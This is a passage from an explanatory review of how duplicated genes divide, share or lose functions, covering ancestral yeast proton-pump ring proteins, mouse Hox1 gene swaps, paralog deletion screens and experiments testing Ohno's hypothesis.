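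Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed four ancestral proteins from 139 sequences in this family. Anc.3-11 is the single protein that existed before the duplication. Anc.3 and Anc.11 are its two descendants in the last common ancestor of living fungi, and Anc.16 is the ancestor of Vma16. They put synthetic genes for these proteins into yeast strains that lacked one or more ring proteins.

Yeast without a working pump can grow on ordinary laboratory medium but not on medium with a lot of calcium, so growth at high calcium shows that an added protein has restored the pump. The group used a dye that glows in acidic compartments to confirm that the pump was working. When they removed amino acids that the pump needs for its activity, the ancestral proteins no longer restored growth.

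Anc.3-11 restored growth in yeast that lacked either Vma3 or Vma11, and partly restored it in yeast that lacked both, which neither modern protein can do. Together, Anc.3-11 and Anc.16 restored growth in yeast that lacked all three ring proteins, so a two-protein ring could work in place of the three-protein ring in a modern cell.

Of the later proteins, Anc.3 could replace only Vma3, and Anc.11 only Vma11. The table gives the group's growth scores, from 0 for no growth to 6 for normal growth.

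| Protein added | Growth without Vma3 | Growth without Vma11 |
|---|---|---|
| Anc.3-11 | 4 | 2 |
| Anc.3 | 6 | 0 |
| Anc.11 | 0 | 6 |
| Anc.3-11 with mutation V15F | 0 | 4 |
| Anc.3-11 with mutation M22I | 5 | 1 |

The ancestral sequences are estimates, so the group also built versions of Anc.3-11 and Anc.16 with other amino acids that had a probability above 20 percent. None of these changes stopped the proteins from working. Four alignment methods also gave the same family tree. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from a few errors in the estimates, although these checks can't show that any reconstructed protein is exactly the one that existed.

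### How each copy lost part of the ring

Each subunit's contact surfaces determine which subunits can sit on either side of it. Finnigan and colleagues labeled the three kinds of contact P, Q and R. Vma16 has a Q contact on one side and an R contact on the other, while P contacts join the remaining subunits to each other. Vma3 can form P and Q but not R, so a chain of Vma3 subunits can attach to the Q side of Vma16 but can't close the ring on the R side. Vma11 can close the ring because it forms R with Vma16 and P with a neighboring Vma3, but it can't replace Vma3 on the Q side of Vma16.

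To find out when these limits arose, the group joined each ancestral protein to one side or the other of Vma16, forcing it into a known position. Anc.3-11 worked on both sides, Anc.3 only on the Q side and Anc.11 only on the R side. The test does not show whether Anc.11 had lost the Q contact, one of its P contacts or both.

Right after the duplication, the two copies were identical and could fill the ring in any combination. Later, the Vma3 lineage lost the ability to form contact R, and the Vma11 lineage lost one or both of the other contacts. After that, neither copy could complete the ring alone. The subfunctions here are surfaces on a protein rather than the regulatory elements in the DDC model's calculations, but the logic of complementary loss is the same.

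The group also used the reconstructed proteins to look for the mutations responsible. The lineages leading to Anc.3 and Anc.11 had accumulated 25 and 31 amino acid changes, respectively. The group introduced each of the changes that living fungi have strongly conserved into Anc.3-11 separately. V15F, a change from valine to phenylalanine on the way to Anc.11, destroyed the ancestor's ability to act as Vma3. M22I, a change from methionine to isoleucine on the way to Anc.3, greatly reduced its ability to act as Vma11 but left its ability to act as Vma3 intact.

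One mutation in each copy was therefore enough to reproduce most of the split. M22I left some of the Vma11 function in place, so other mutations must have contributed. Another mutation on the lineage to Anc.3, N88T, made Anc.3-11 worse at both functions. Anc.3 has N88T and still works well as Vma3, so other mutations must have made it tolerable. A mutation's effect can depend on which others are already present, so a change that is harmless or harmful in the reconstructed ancestor may have had a different effect when it first occurred.

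### One mouse gene in place of two

Hox genes help lay out an embryo's body from head to tail by turning other genes on and off. The ancestor of the vertebrates had a single Hox1 gene, and duplications about half a billion years ago produced four. Mammals have lost one, and another plays almost no part in shaping the brain. The hindbrain needs the remaining two, *Hoxa1* and *Hoxb1*, to develop normally. Mice without *Hoxa1* die soon after birth because the brain circuits that control breathing are malformed. Mice without *Hoxb1* survive but have paralyzed faces.

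The two genes work in sequence. Retinoic acid, a signaling molecule made from vitamin A, turns on *Hoxa1*. As *Cellular and Molecular Underpinnings of Neuronal Assembly in the Central Auditory System* describes, the HoxA1 protein then helps turn on *Hoxb1* in one segment of the hindbrain. There the HoxB1 protein binds to the autoregulatory element of its own gene and keeps the gene active after *Hoxa1* shuts down. *Hoxa1* is active for about a day and *Hoxb1* for several days more.

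Petr Tvrdik and Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah published their experiments on the pair in 2006. They first swapped the coding regions, so that each gene's regulatory elements controlled the other gene's protein. The mice developed normally, although only about half of the amino acids in the two proteins match. This suggested that the important differences between the genes were mainly in their regulation. *Hoxa1* might therefore be able to do both jobs if it could also keep itself active.

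They therefore disabled *Hoxb1* and inserted its autoregulatory element, which is 107 DNA letters long, into the control region of *Hoxa1*. Mice with two copies of the composite gene survived and moved their faces normally, as Shekhar reported at the time in *Gene evolution reversed*. *The limits of subfunctionalization* (MacCarthy and Bergman, 2007) summarizes the outcome as "no marked disparity" with normal mice.

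The composite gene combines a modern protein-coding region with two modern sets of controls, and it worked in a modern mouse. This shows that one Hox1 gene can do both jobs, but not that the ancestral gene did. It is also uncertain whether the ancestor had the autoregulatory element. *Evolution of anterior Hox regulatory elements among chordates* found regulation of Hox genes by Hox proteins in the sea squirt *Ciona* but not in amphioxus, a small fishlike invertebrate. Regulatory DNA from the sea squirt's Hox1 gene also worked in mouse and chicken embryos, in the same hindbrain segment where *Hoxb1* keeps itself active. Sea squirts are more closely related to vertebrates than amphioxus is, so the element probably existed before the vertebrate duplications.

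The exchanged proteins were also not quite equivalent. *Regulatory evolution of the Hox1 gene* (2006), a commentary, reports that HoxB1 activates the autoregulatory element more strongly than HoxA1 does. Mice that made only HoxA1 from both genes developed fewer facial motor neurons. Mice that made only HoxB1 had too much Hox1 activity and were less likely to survive. Mice tolerated the full exchange better because it kept one weak activator and one strong one.

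### Mice in competition

A mouse can look healthy in a cage and still leave fewer offspring in the wild. In *Mouse fitness measures reveal incomplete functional redundancy of Hox paralogous group 1*, Ruff, Saffarini, Tvrdik, Capecchi and colleagues (2017) tested for this by releasing mice into three 30-square-meter enclosures, where males competed for territories. Each enclosure held 10 males and 20 females for 25 weeks. Half of the animals had a *Hoxa1* gene that made the HoxB1 protein, and the other half were controls. Every five weeks, the researchers removed and genotyped the new pups.

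In ordinary breeding cages, the altered gene did not change litter sizes or the proportions of genotypes among pups. In the enclosures, mice with the altered gene had 77.9 percent as many offspring as the controls. The team's earlier experiment tested the reverse change, a *Hoxb1* gene that made HoxA1, and those mice had 64.4 percent as many offspring as their controls. The cause of the new deficit is unclear, since every founder survived to the end and neither group consistently held more territories.

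These trials tested exchanged proteins, so they did not directly measure the composite gene's fitness. But the mice with the composite gene made HoxA1 and no HoxB1, like the mice that had 64.4 percent as many offspring, so they would probably also be at a disadvantage in an enclosure. "Normal" in the 2006 experiment therefore means normal development and movement under laboratory conditions.

### The four tests

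The two cases fare differently on the four tests of strict subfunctionalization.

| Test | Yeast ring | Mouse Hox1 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Passes: Anc.3-11 fills the positions of both copies | Probable: a composite gene can do both jobs, and sea squirts have similar regulation |
| Loss | Passes: each copy lost contacts that Anc.3-11 could form | Probable: each gene is weak in a form of control that the other has kept |
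| No gain | Uncertain: no new function found, but each copy fits its own position better | Doubtful: HoxB1 seems to have become a stronger activator |
| Need | Passes for the pump, though yeast can live without it on ordinary medium | Passes: losing either gene causes severe defects |

The yeast result comes closest to a direct demonstration, but the growth scores complicate the claim that nothing improved. Anc.3 and Anc.11 each reached the normal score of 6 in their own positions, whereas Anc.3-11 reached only 4 and 2 in those positions. V15F alone raised the score for the Vma11 position from 2 to 4, so natural selection might have favored it.

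These differences may also come from the experiment. Anc.3-11 had to work with modern yeast proteins that had evolved alongside the specialized copies for hundreds of millions of years, so part of its disadvantage may be a poor fit with those proteins. The scores are rough, too, and come from a single stressful condition. Finnigan and colleagues accept that specialization may have increased fitness. They claim only that losses are sufficient to explain the change, and they know of no evidence that Vma11 has any function its ancestor lacked.

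The case for a gain is stronger for the mouse genes. According to the published legend reproduced in *Regulatory evolution of the Hox1 gene*, *Hoxa1* and *Hoxb1* may have enhanced the controls they kept, and HoxB1 gradually became the more potent activator. The Hox1 pair is therefore a good example of divided labor but a weaker example of division by loss alone.

A gain doesn't require positive selection, however. MacCarthy and Bergman simulated populations of small gene networks after a genome doubling, accepting any mutation that left the network's pattern of activity over time unchanged, including new regulatory links. Pairs that had divided the ancestral links between them became common at first and then declined, while pairs with new links increased until they were the majority. A new link can replace an old one without changing the outcome, so controls that look new may have spread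 by drift. The simulated genes were either on or off, and the populations had only 500 members, so the simulations show that this can happen but not how often.

### More parts without better performance

The fungal ring has three kinds of protein in a fixed arrangement, and its ancestor had two. The yeast experiments support an explanation called constructive neutral evolution, in which a system comes to need more parts without working any better. This differs from the common assumption that selection adds parts because each one improves the system. In the ring, one gene was duplicated, and each copy then lost a different function.

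Each of these steps is easy because mutations that damage a protein surface are much more common than mutations that create a useful one, and here a single mutation in each copy caused most of the change. Returning to two proteins would be harder because it would require specific mutations to restore the lost contacts. In the University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012), Joseph Thornton, one of the researchers, described molecular machines as "cobbled together during evolution by tinkering, degradation, and good luck".

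The experiments can't establish that drift alone spread these mutations. A mutation behaves as neutral when its effect on fitness is smaller than roughly one divided by the effective population size. For an effective population of 100,000, that threshold is 0.001 percent. Neither a growth test on a plate nor an enclosure trial of 90 mice can detect a difference that small. In Shekhar's report, the geneticist Jonathan Eggenschwiler made a similar point about the composite mouse gene, suggesting that a slight advantage of having two specialized genes might show only over long evolutionary periods.

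Population size is a problem for the neutral account of the ring, because many fungi have enormous populations and Ward and Durrett calculated that a neutral division of labor is very unlikely in large populations. The effective size of the population in which the ring changed is unknown. If it was large, a small advantage, such as the better fit that V15F gave in the Vma11 position, becomes a more plausible part of the explanation.

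*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications that resemble the divergence of Vma3 and Vma11. This repetition is expected if a few common mutations are enough to cause the split, but it is also a usual sign of selection, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* treats the fungal ring as a plausible neutral increase in complexity and contrasts it with reconstructions of ancestral hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. In hemoglobin's evolution, single proteins first joined into pairs, which may have had no benefit. When the pairs joined into groups of four, the protein immediately gained useful properties, including cooperativity, in which binding one oxygen molecule makes it easier to bind the next.

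## Deleting duplicate genes in yeast and human cells

The yeast ring and the mouse Hox1 genes are two detailed examples of how gene copies came to share a job. Deletion screens cover hundreds of gene pairs at once. Researchers remove one copy or both, then measure how well the cell grows and what happens to the other copy's protein. A pair shows compensation if the remaining copy takes over some of the lost copy's work, and dependency if the remaining copy stops working properly.

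### Single and double deletions

Losing a gene that has a duplicate tends to do less harm than losing one without. Gu and colleagues found this in an early analysis of yeast deletion strains. Dandage and Landry (2019), in *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells*, looked for the same pattern in CRISPR screens of 455 human cell lines, nearly all from cancers. In such a screen, each cell receives a guide RNA, a short molecule that directs an enzyme to cut and disable one gene. Cells that lose an important gene divide more slowly, so their guide becomes rarer in the culture. In all 455 lines, losing a duplicated gene did less harm on average than losing a single-copy gene.

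The smaller effect of losing a paralog doesn't prove that the other copy compensates. The paralogs were less active than the single-copy genes and had fewer binding partners, and losing such genes tends to do less harm. Dandage and Landry calculated that lower activity accounted for only part of the difference.

Double deletions are a stronger test, because removing both members of a backup pair should do much more harm than expected from the two single deletions. In the extreme case, synthetic lethality, cells survive either loss but not both. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* examines 494 duplicate pairs in a large set of yeast double mutants. Losing both genes harmed growth more than expected from the single deletions for 39.5 percent of pairs from the genome doubling about 100 million years ago, 18.4 percent of pairs from small-scale duplications, and about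 7 percent of random pairs. The interactions between duplicates were also stronger, with average scores of −0.42 for genome-doubling pairs and −0.33 for small-scale pairs, compared with about −0.07 for random pairs.

About three in five pairs from the genome doubling therefore showed no backup in this test. Backup also weakens with age. Small-scale duplications happened at many different times, and silent mutations, which change the DNA but not the protein, give a rough measure of their age. Among the ten backup pairs young enough to date this way, the number of silent mutations explained about 72 percent of the variation in backup strength. This is a small sample, but the trend fits neutral decay. The other 32 small-scale pairs with backup were too old to date, so something has probably preserved their overlap.

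### Triple deletions

A double deletion shows that two paralogs overlap in function, but not by how much. Deleting a third gene can help measure the overlap. Suppose A and B are paralogs, and C supports the same process by another route. If A and B do the same job, a cell can lose C and either paralog without much harm, because the other paralog still works. Only losing all three does serious harm. If A has a job of its own that C also supports, losing just A and C is harmful.

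Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis*, applied this idea to 240 yeast gene pairs from the genome doubling. They built strains that lacked one copy or both and crossed them with strains with defects in about 1,200 other genes, roughly a fifth of the genome. They used colony size to measure the fitness of 537,911 double mutants and 256,861 triple mutants. They counted a triple mutant as a negative interaction only if it grew worse than expected from the single and double mutants.

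For each pair, they calculated the trigenic interaction fraction:

trigenic interaction fraction = T / (T + D)

T is the number of negative interactions that involve the loss of both copies and a third gene, and D is the number that involve the loss of one copy and another gene. The pair *ECM13* and *YJR115W* had T = 40 and D = 12, so T was 0.77 of the total. Biologists did not know what these genes do, but their triple interactions suggested a role involving microtubules, the fibers that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. Cells lacking both genes were unusually sensitive to a drug that disrupts microtubules and slow to form the structure that separates the chromosomes.

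Of the 161 pairs with at least six interactions, 114 had a fraction below 0.4 and 47 had a higher one. *MRS3* and *MRS4*, which carry iron into the mitochondria, scored about 0.85. *SKI7* and *HBS1* scored low. Their proteins both recognize stalled ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, but respond to different kinds of stall. These results suggest that most surviving pairs in this sample have mainly separate jobs, while a minority still share most of theirs.

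In about a third of the negative triple interactions, no two of the three genes had interacted in the screen, so the harm could not have been predicted from single or double deletions. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the interactions they reported may be false and that the method misses about 40 percent of the real ones, so some of these cases may involve double interactions that the screen missed.

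The choice of pairs also affects the proportions. The 240 pairs were 44 percent of those that survive from the genome doubling. Kuzmin and colleagues could not include pairs where deleting both genes kills the cell, which left out some of the strongest cases of backup. Seventy-nine pairs had too few interactions to classify. These tended to belong to larger gene families, where a third relative may cover for both.

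The results also depend on the scoring formula. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* reanalyzes the data with a consistently multiplicative formula for interactions among three genes, which extends the network of functionally redundant genes by almost 25 percent.

### When one copy needs the other

Some paralogs make a cell more fragile instead of backing each other up. Diss, Gagnon-Arsenault and colleagues (2017), in *Gene duplication can impart fragility, not robustness*, measured how strongly yeast proteins bind to their partners with and without their paralog. They split an enzyme into two parts and attached each part to a different protein. When the proteins bind, the parts come together and the enzyme lets the cell grow on a restrictive medium, so colony size indicates how much of the protein complex has formed.

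They tested both proteins in 56 pairs. Deleting one copy strengthened the other's binding in 22 pairs, affecting 91 interactions, and weakened it in 19 pairs, affecting 137 interactions. Few pairs showed both effects. In 14 of the 19 pairs where binding weakened, only one protein depended on the other.

Dependent paralogs often bind to each other. Many of these pairs descend from a protein that bound to copies of itself, so the two versions could still bind to each other after the duplication. When only one paralog depended on the other, the dependent protein was usually the less abundant of the two, and its level fell further when its paralog was missing. The amount of its messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein, did not explain the drop. The protein is probably unstable unless it is bound to its paralog.

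Deleting the supporting copy of such a pair removes some of the function of both copies, and it harmed growth more than deleting the dependent copy did. In a fully dependent pair, once one copy is gone, losing the other adds little damage. Deleting both therefore does less harm than expected from the two single deletions, whereas in a backup pair it does more.

Dependency can also preserve a pair without redundancy, because if losing one copy is as bad as losing both, selection acts against losing either. Diss and colleagues found support for this in fission yeast, whose lineage split off before the genome doubling. Genes whose fission yeast counterparts make self-binding proteins have stayed duplicated in more of the species that inherited the doubling. Selection for more of the paired protein could also have contributed.

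Dandage and Landry tested whether physical binding makes duplicates less protective in human cells. In most cell lines, losing a paralog that binds to its sister protein did more harm than losing one that doesn't. But the binding paralogs were also more active and had more partners of other kinds. The link between binding and harm weakened when they controlled for these two factors, especially the number of partners, so they concluded that most of the extra harm was indirect. Still, among paralogs that bind to each other, the loss tended to be more harmful when the contact surface between the two proteins was larger, which suggests some direct dependency.

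### Proteins that move or change in amount

A protein can also respond to the loss of its paralog by moving to another part of the cell. Dandage, Papkov and colleagues (2025), in *Single-cell imaging of protein dynamics of paralogs reveals sources of gene retention*, fluorescently tagged both proteins in each of 82 yeast paralog pairs. They photographed about 460,000 cells, some with the tagged protein's paralog and some without it. A neural network turned each cell's image into 128 numbers that reflect the protein's location and amount. The researchers measured how far the average of these numbers shifted when the paralog was missing. In 32 of the 164 proteins (20 percent), the shift exceeded a threshold based on randomly paired proteins and visual inspection.

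The team reports that dependency was twice as common as compensation. This matches the nine proteins that visibly changed location, of which six showed dependency and three compensation. But among the 30 proteins whose amount changed significantly, increases and decreases were equally common. The two-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence about duplicates in general, especially since the sample consisted of pairs whose proteins normally occupy different places and the cells grew in a single rich medium.

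*PARPAL* (Greco, Zapata and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for each protein. The table converts some of its figures into percentages. Changes counted only if they were increases of at least about 15 percent or decreases of at least about 13 percent.

| Protein observed | Paralog deleted | Change in amount | Change in location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gga1 | Gga2 | +11% (too small to count) | Cytoplasm to Golgi |
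| Gga2 | Gga1 | −29% | None recorded |
| Cue4 | Cue1 | +203% | Endoplasmic reticulum to cytoplasm |
| Hms2 | Skn7 | +14% (too small to count) | Nucleus to cytoplasm |
| Por2 | Por1 | +67% | Mitochondria to cytoplasm |
| Faa1 | Faa4 | +125% | None recorded |
| Faa4 | Faa1 | −21% | None recorded |

Gga1 and Gga2 help move material through the Golgi, a compartment that sorts proteins. When Gga2 is deleted, Gga1 compensates by gathering at the Golgi, where Gga2 is normally found. Gga2 depends on Gga1, however, and its level falls when Gga1 is deleted.

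After the loss of Por1, the amount of Por2 rose by two-thirds, which looks like compensation. But Por2 also moved out of the mitochondria, where both proteins normally work, so Dandage, Papkov and colleagues classified the move as dependency. A survey that measured only total protein would have counted Por2 as a backup.

### Standing overlap and responsive backup

Compensation can work in two ways. In a standing overlap, the remaining copy could already do the lost copy's work before the deletion. In a responsive backup, the loss of one copy makes the cell increase its expression of the other.

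Most of the compensation that Diss and colleagues observed seems to come from overlap that existed before the deletion. None of the compensating pairs showed a significant change in mRNA, and only one showed a clearly significant change in protein, which was small. They proposed that the two copies compete to bind the same partners. Under this proposal, the copy that binds more strongly usually occupies the partners, and the weaker one can take its place once the stronger one is gone.

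To test this, they made cells overproduce the compensating copy in five pairs and measured how well the other copy still bound to its partners. At the higher dose, 41 of 79 interactions weakened more than control interactions of similar strength, compared with 16 at the lower dose. Interactions that had shown compensation in the deletion experiment were more likely to weaken. A pair can therefore appear to have separate jobs in a normal cell because one protein keeps the other away from their shared partners.

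Kafri and colleagues described responsive backup in yeast, where losing one copy of some duplicate pairs increased transcription of the other. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and a later survey by DeLuna and colleagues, which found that cells made more of the remaining protein after a deletion in just over 10 percent of 202 yeast pairs. The increase occurred only when the cell needed the missing function, so a screen in one medium would miss some of these responses.

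Venkatesh and colleagues looked for the same effect in human cancer. They started with a cell line that has only one copy of most chromosomes, so one mutation can disable a gene completely. They obtained lines with mutations in 34 paralogs and confirmed that the protein had decreased for 23 of them. Among the 46 pairs they could then test, the other protein rose in 14 and fell in 3. For example, losing the DDX5 protein raised the amount of DDX17, and vice versa. The researchers had favored genes they expected to compensate, so these proportions don't apply to paralogs in general.

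They then analyzed protein measurements from 930 tumors. For each paralog that many tumors had partly lost, usually through the deletion of one of its two alleles, they checked whether the related protein was more or less abundant. In 5,128 tests, it was more abundant in 603 (12 percent) and less abundant in 532 (10 percent), so compensation and dependency were again about equally common.

In tumors, cells that already had more of the second protein may have been more likely to survive losing the first. This would produce the same association even if the loss did not raise the level of the second protein. The knockout lines are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers knew which mutation had been introduced. Only four of the compensating pairs from those lines also appeared in the tumor results.

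Compensating pairs were especially common among pairs already known to be synthetic lethal. The binding partners of compensating pairs also tended to be essential to the cell. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the extra protein keeps important protein complexes working after one paralog is lost, but leaves the tumor cell reliant on the other. A drug that blocked the surviving paralog might then kill the tumor cell and spare normal cells, which still have both genes.

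### Why the overlap lasts

If two copies can replace each other, drift should eventually silence one of them, unless an asymmetry like those Krakauer and Nowak described protects the pair. Dandage and Landry note that the benefit of backup alone is too small to preserve both copies unless the mutation rate or the population is exceptionally large. With a null mutation rate of one in a million, a spare copy helps only about one descendant in a million per generation, the one whose other copy has just failed.

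Selection can more easily preserve overlap as a by-product of something else. One possibility is dosage, where the cell needs the combined output of both genes. Yeast seems to have kept some metabolic genes in duplicate because they supply large amounts of enzyme. Selection can keep both copies even if they remain interchangeable in function, because losing either one reduces the total. Kuzmin and colleagues expected such pairs to have high trigenic interaction fractions, but found likely dosage pairs in both the high and low groups, so dosage probably explains only part of the lasting overlap.

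Another possibility is that the shared function and the separate ones use the same parts of the protein, which Kuzmin and colleagues call entanglement. A mutation that removed the shared function would then also damage the copy's own function. Embedded regulatory elements in the duplication–degeneration–complementation model are similar, except that the shared part is a DNA site, which selection protects because each copy needs it for something else.

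To look for such constraints, the researchers estimated how fast each position in a protein had evolved. They counted a pair as constrained if the two paralogs' patterns of evolutionary rates resembled each other at least as closely as either resembled that of the corresponding protein from a species that never underwent the genome doubling. Constrained pairs were more common among pairs with a high trigenic interaction fraction, and more common still among synthetic lethal pairs.

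The iron carriers Mrs3 and Mrs4 fit this account. They share about 76 percent of their amino acids, and all carriers of their kind have the same three-part structure, which limits how far they can diverge. Mrs3 also transports copper, so a pair can keep a shared function while one member has another that its partner lacks. Ski7 and Hbs1 share only about 26 percent of their amino acids, and Ski7 has lost sections that Hbs1 retains.

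Kuzmin and colleagues also simulated the evolution of duplicate genes with different degrees of entanglement. They propose that pairs with little entanglement tend to divide their functions and diverge, while highly entangled pairs tend to return to a single copy. The second outcome follows from the earlier model. If a gene can't lose one function without losing them all, its copies can't divide its functions, and the first disabling mutation leaves a single working gene. Pairs with intermediate entanglement can divide some functions and share others indefinitely. Selection preserves both genes for the functions they no longer share, so they continue to back each other up for the functions they still have in common.

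This explanation satisfies one of Krakauer and Nowak's conditions, that mutation should destroy a gene's backup function less easily than its partner's main function. But the evidence from living yeast is only a correlation, because two proteins that still do the same job would evolve under similar constraints whatever had kept them alike. The older backup pairs in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* also tend to belong to the same protein complexes and share binding partners, as both dosage and entanglement would predict.

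## Tests of whether a spare gene copy speeds up new functions

Susumu Ohno argued in his 1970 book *Evolution by Gene Duplication* that redundancy helps genes acquire new functions. He reasoned that once selection relaxes on one copy, that copy can accumulate "formerly forbidden mutations" while the other performs the original function, and that some of these mutations may eventually add up to a new function. The overlap that survives between yeast paralogs does not show whether redundancy has this effect.

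The hypothesis predicts that an organism with two copies of a gene will tolerate more mutations, that its genes will therefore become more varied, and that new functions will appear sooner. But harmful mutations are so much more common than useful ones that they will usually disable the spare copy before it acquires a new function, a problem that geneticists call Ohno's dilemma.

### A fluorescent protein in one copy and in two

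Comparisons of living genomes can't settle whether a spare gene copy speeds up new functions, because they mostly include the pairs that survived. In *A direct experimental test of Ohno’s hypothesis*, Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) evolved a gene in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, starting with either one working copy or two. The gene codes for coGFP, a fluorescent protein from a marine animal. The starting version glows about equally in blue and green, and mutations can shift the balance, so a change of color can stand in for a new function.

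The genes were on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the bacterial chromosome. Cells often gain or lose repeated stretches of DNA, so the team placed the two copies in opposite directions to keep their number fixed. A different chemical turned on each copy, so the team could test them separately. The control plasmid also had two copies, but three amino acid changes disabled one of them.

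In each round, the team mutated the genes, adding about two amino acid changes per copy, and put them into fresh plasmids and bacteria. A sorting machine then picked out the cells with the desired fluorescence, keeping the brightest 60 percent in the first round, 1 percent in the second and 0.01 percent in each later round. The team used six selection regimes: green, blue, both colors, green without blue, blue without green, and no selection. They ran each regime three times with one gene copy and three times with two, for a total of 36 experiments of five rounds each.

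The table gives the results under selection for green.

| Measure | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Variants still fluorescent after the first mutagenesis | 26% | 41% |
| Variants still fluorescent after the second mutagenesis | 18% | 36% |
| Amino acid changes per gene after round 1 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Amino acid changes per gene after round 2 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Amino acid changes per gene after round 4 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
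| Round when a key pair of mutations passed 1% frequency | 4 | 3 |

The first two predictions held, but only briefly. A single copy lost its fluorescence in about 74 percent of cases. If two copies failed independently, both would fail in about 55 percent of cases (0.74²), close to the 59 percent the team observed. Two-copy populations also accumulated more mutations per gene and became more varied. These differences shrank as the spare copies stopped working. When the team sampled about 300 variants per round and turned on one copy at a time, 38 percent of cells had a nonfunctional copy after the first round and 81 percent after the fourth.

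The new color did not evolve faster in populations with two gene copies. Two-copy populations were greener throughout, but they started about 1.5 times as bright because they made more protein. Relative to their starting points, one-copy populations were ahead in rounds 1, 2 and 5, and the two groups did not differ significantly in rounds 3 and 4. eLife's plain-language summary, *The value of gene duplication*, reports that duplication did not speed up the evolution of blue light either.

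Mihajlovic and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a single mutation is enough to shift the protein toward green, and such mutations appeared in the first round in large populations, whether they had one copy or two. A function that required several mutations might benefit more from a spare copy, and useful combinations appeared earlier in the two-copy populations, although they were rare and varied between replicates. Second, a spare copy that loses its function within a few rounds has little time to contribute.

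The experiment also had little power to detect a small benefit. With three replicates per group, the team's one-sided rank test reaches significance only if every population in one group ranks above every population in the other. The high mutation rate and intense selection were unlike natural conditions, and the result comes from one protein.

The experiment also excluded the advantage that duplication often gives in nature by increasing a gene's activity. One-copy and two-copy cells evolved separately, so the brighter two-copy cells never competed with the others, and the number of copies could not rise above two. In the innovation–amplification–divergence model, which *Adaptation dynamics between copy-number and point mutations* describes, a gene starts with a weak side activity that becomes useful. Cells with extra copies have more of this activity, so selection favors them from the start,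 and the copies can last long enough for point mutations to improve one of them. The cell then loses the superfluous copies. The *E. coli* result is therefore evidence against Ohno's idea that redundancy alone speeds up innovation, but not against duplication as a source of new functions.

Yeast genomes also show a brief burst of faster evolution after duplication. *A burst of protein sequence evolution* (2007) compares 85 genes that stayed duplicated in four species after the genome doubling with 808 that returned to a single copy. In the first 10 million years or so, the duplicates' proteins evolved at about 3.4 times the rate of comparable single-copy proteins. The ratio then fell to 1.28, 1.24 and finally 1.11 in the lineage of baker's yeast. Even the slower member of each pair showed signs of the early burst, which suggests that selection relaxed on both copies, whereas in Ohno's account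 it relaxes on only one. The paper proposes that mutations reduced the activity of both proteins until the cell needed both.

### Routes through division of labor and through rewiring

In Ohno's model, the spare copy is free to change because the organism doesn't need it, but this also means nothing protects it from being lost. Subfunctionalization might solve this problem, because selection then preserves both copies while each can still change in the parts it no longer uses.

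Rastogi and Liberles (2005), in *Subfunctionalization of duplicated genes as a transition state to neofunctionalization*, tested this with simulated proteins, each a chain of 64 amino acids folded into a small cube. Every protein could bind two molecules at overlapping sites but could not bind a third. After duplicating the gene in 1,000 cells, they gave any cell that came to bind the third molecule a 5 percent reproductive advantage. A tenth of the genes lost their function at random in each generation. In one version, a cell survived if its two copies together could bind the first two molecules. In the other, a single copy had to bind both, so a cell died if each copy bound only one.

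The versions with and without subfunctionalization produced nearly the same number of cells with the new function for the first 60 generations. By generation 200, there were about 594 such cells where subfunctionalization was possible and 552 where it was not. The number of cells that had lost one copy without gaining the new function was 275 with subfunctionalization and 370 without it. At no point had more than 13 of the 1,000 cells subfunctionalized without gaining the new function, while the number that had done both rose to 84.

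Rastogi and Liberles conclude that subfunctionalization is a stage on the way to neofunctionalization, not a final state. Their results support a modest version of this. Allowing division of labor increased the number of cells with the new function by about 8 percent, but most cells with the new function had not divided the old ones. The counts also show each cell at only one moment, so some of the 84 cells that had done both may have gained the new function first.

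In MacCarthy and Bergman's simulated gene networks, new regulatory links spread and duplicate pairs that had divided the original gene's functions became less common, although selection never rewarded novelty. The new links did not change the network's behavior, so anything new evolved only in a limited sense.

MacCarthy and Bergman also found a way for a spare copy to make new arrangements accessible. Suppose a gene receives two inputs that cancel out. Removing both would make no difference, but removing only one would disturb the gene's activity, so a single gene can't lose them one at a time. After duplication, the intact copy can mask the disturbance while the other copy loses first one input and then the second. The simplified copy then works correctly and can mask the same changes in its partner. Redundancy here lets the network pass through an intermediate step that selection would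 otherwise have blocked, which is close to what Ohno had in mind.

This helps to explain the decline in subfunctionalization. In simulations that started from networks where removing any single link caused harm, and where mutations could only delete links, the proportion of subfunctionalized pairs still fell significantly from its peak in two of three settings. Links that had seemed necessary became removable, so both copies could lose them.

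A repressor is a protein that turns a gene off by binding to a DNA site called an operator. In *Evolutionary Potential of a Duplicated Repressor-Operator Pair*, Poelwijk, Kiviet and Tans (2006) simulated a cell with two identical repressors and two identical operators, in which selection favored each repressor controlling only its own operator. They based the simulation on the *lac* repressor of *E. coli*, which controls the genes for digesting lactose. Other researchers had measured in the laboratory how strongly 1,286 combinations of mutant repressors and operators bind, and Poelwijk and colleagues used these data to calculate the binding strength of all the combinations at the ten most important DNA positions.

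Let F₁₂ be the strength with which repressor 2 represses the gene at operator 1, where a value of 1 means no repression, and define F₁₁, F₂₁ and F₂₂ in the same way. Let M₁ and M₂ be the strongest repression that any available repressor achieves at each operator. The fitness of the network is:

Fitness = (F₁₁ / F₂₁) × (F₂₂ / F₁₂) × M₁ × M₂

The two ratios reward exclusive binding, and the M terms reward tight binding. If every interaction starts at 200, the fitness is 1 × 1 × 200 × 200 = 40,000. The best network found had an F₁₁ of 520, an F₂₂ of 200 and cross-interactions of 1, for a fitness of about 10 billion.

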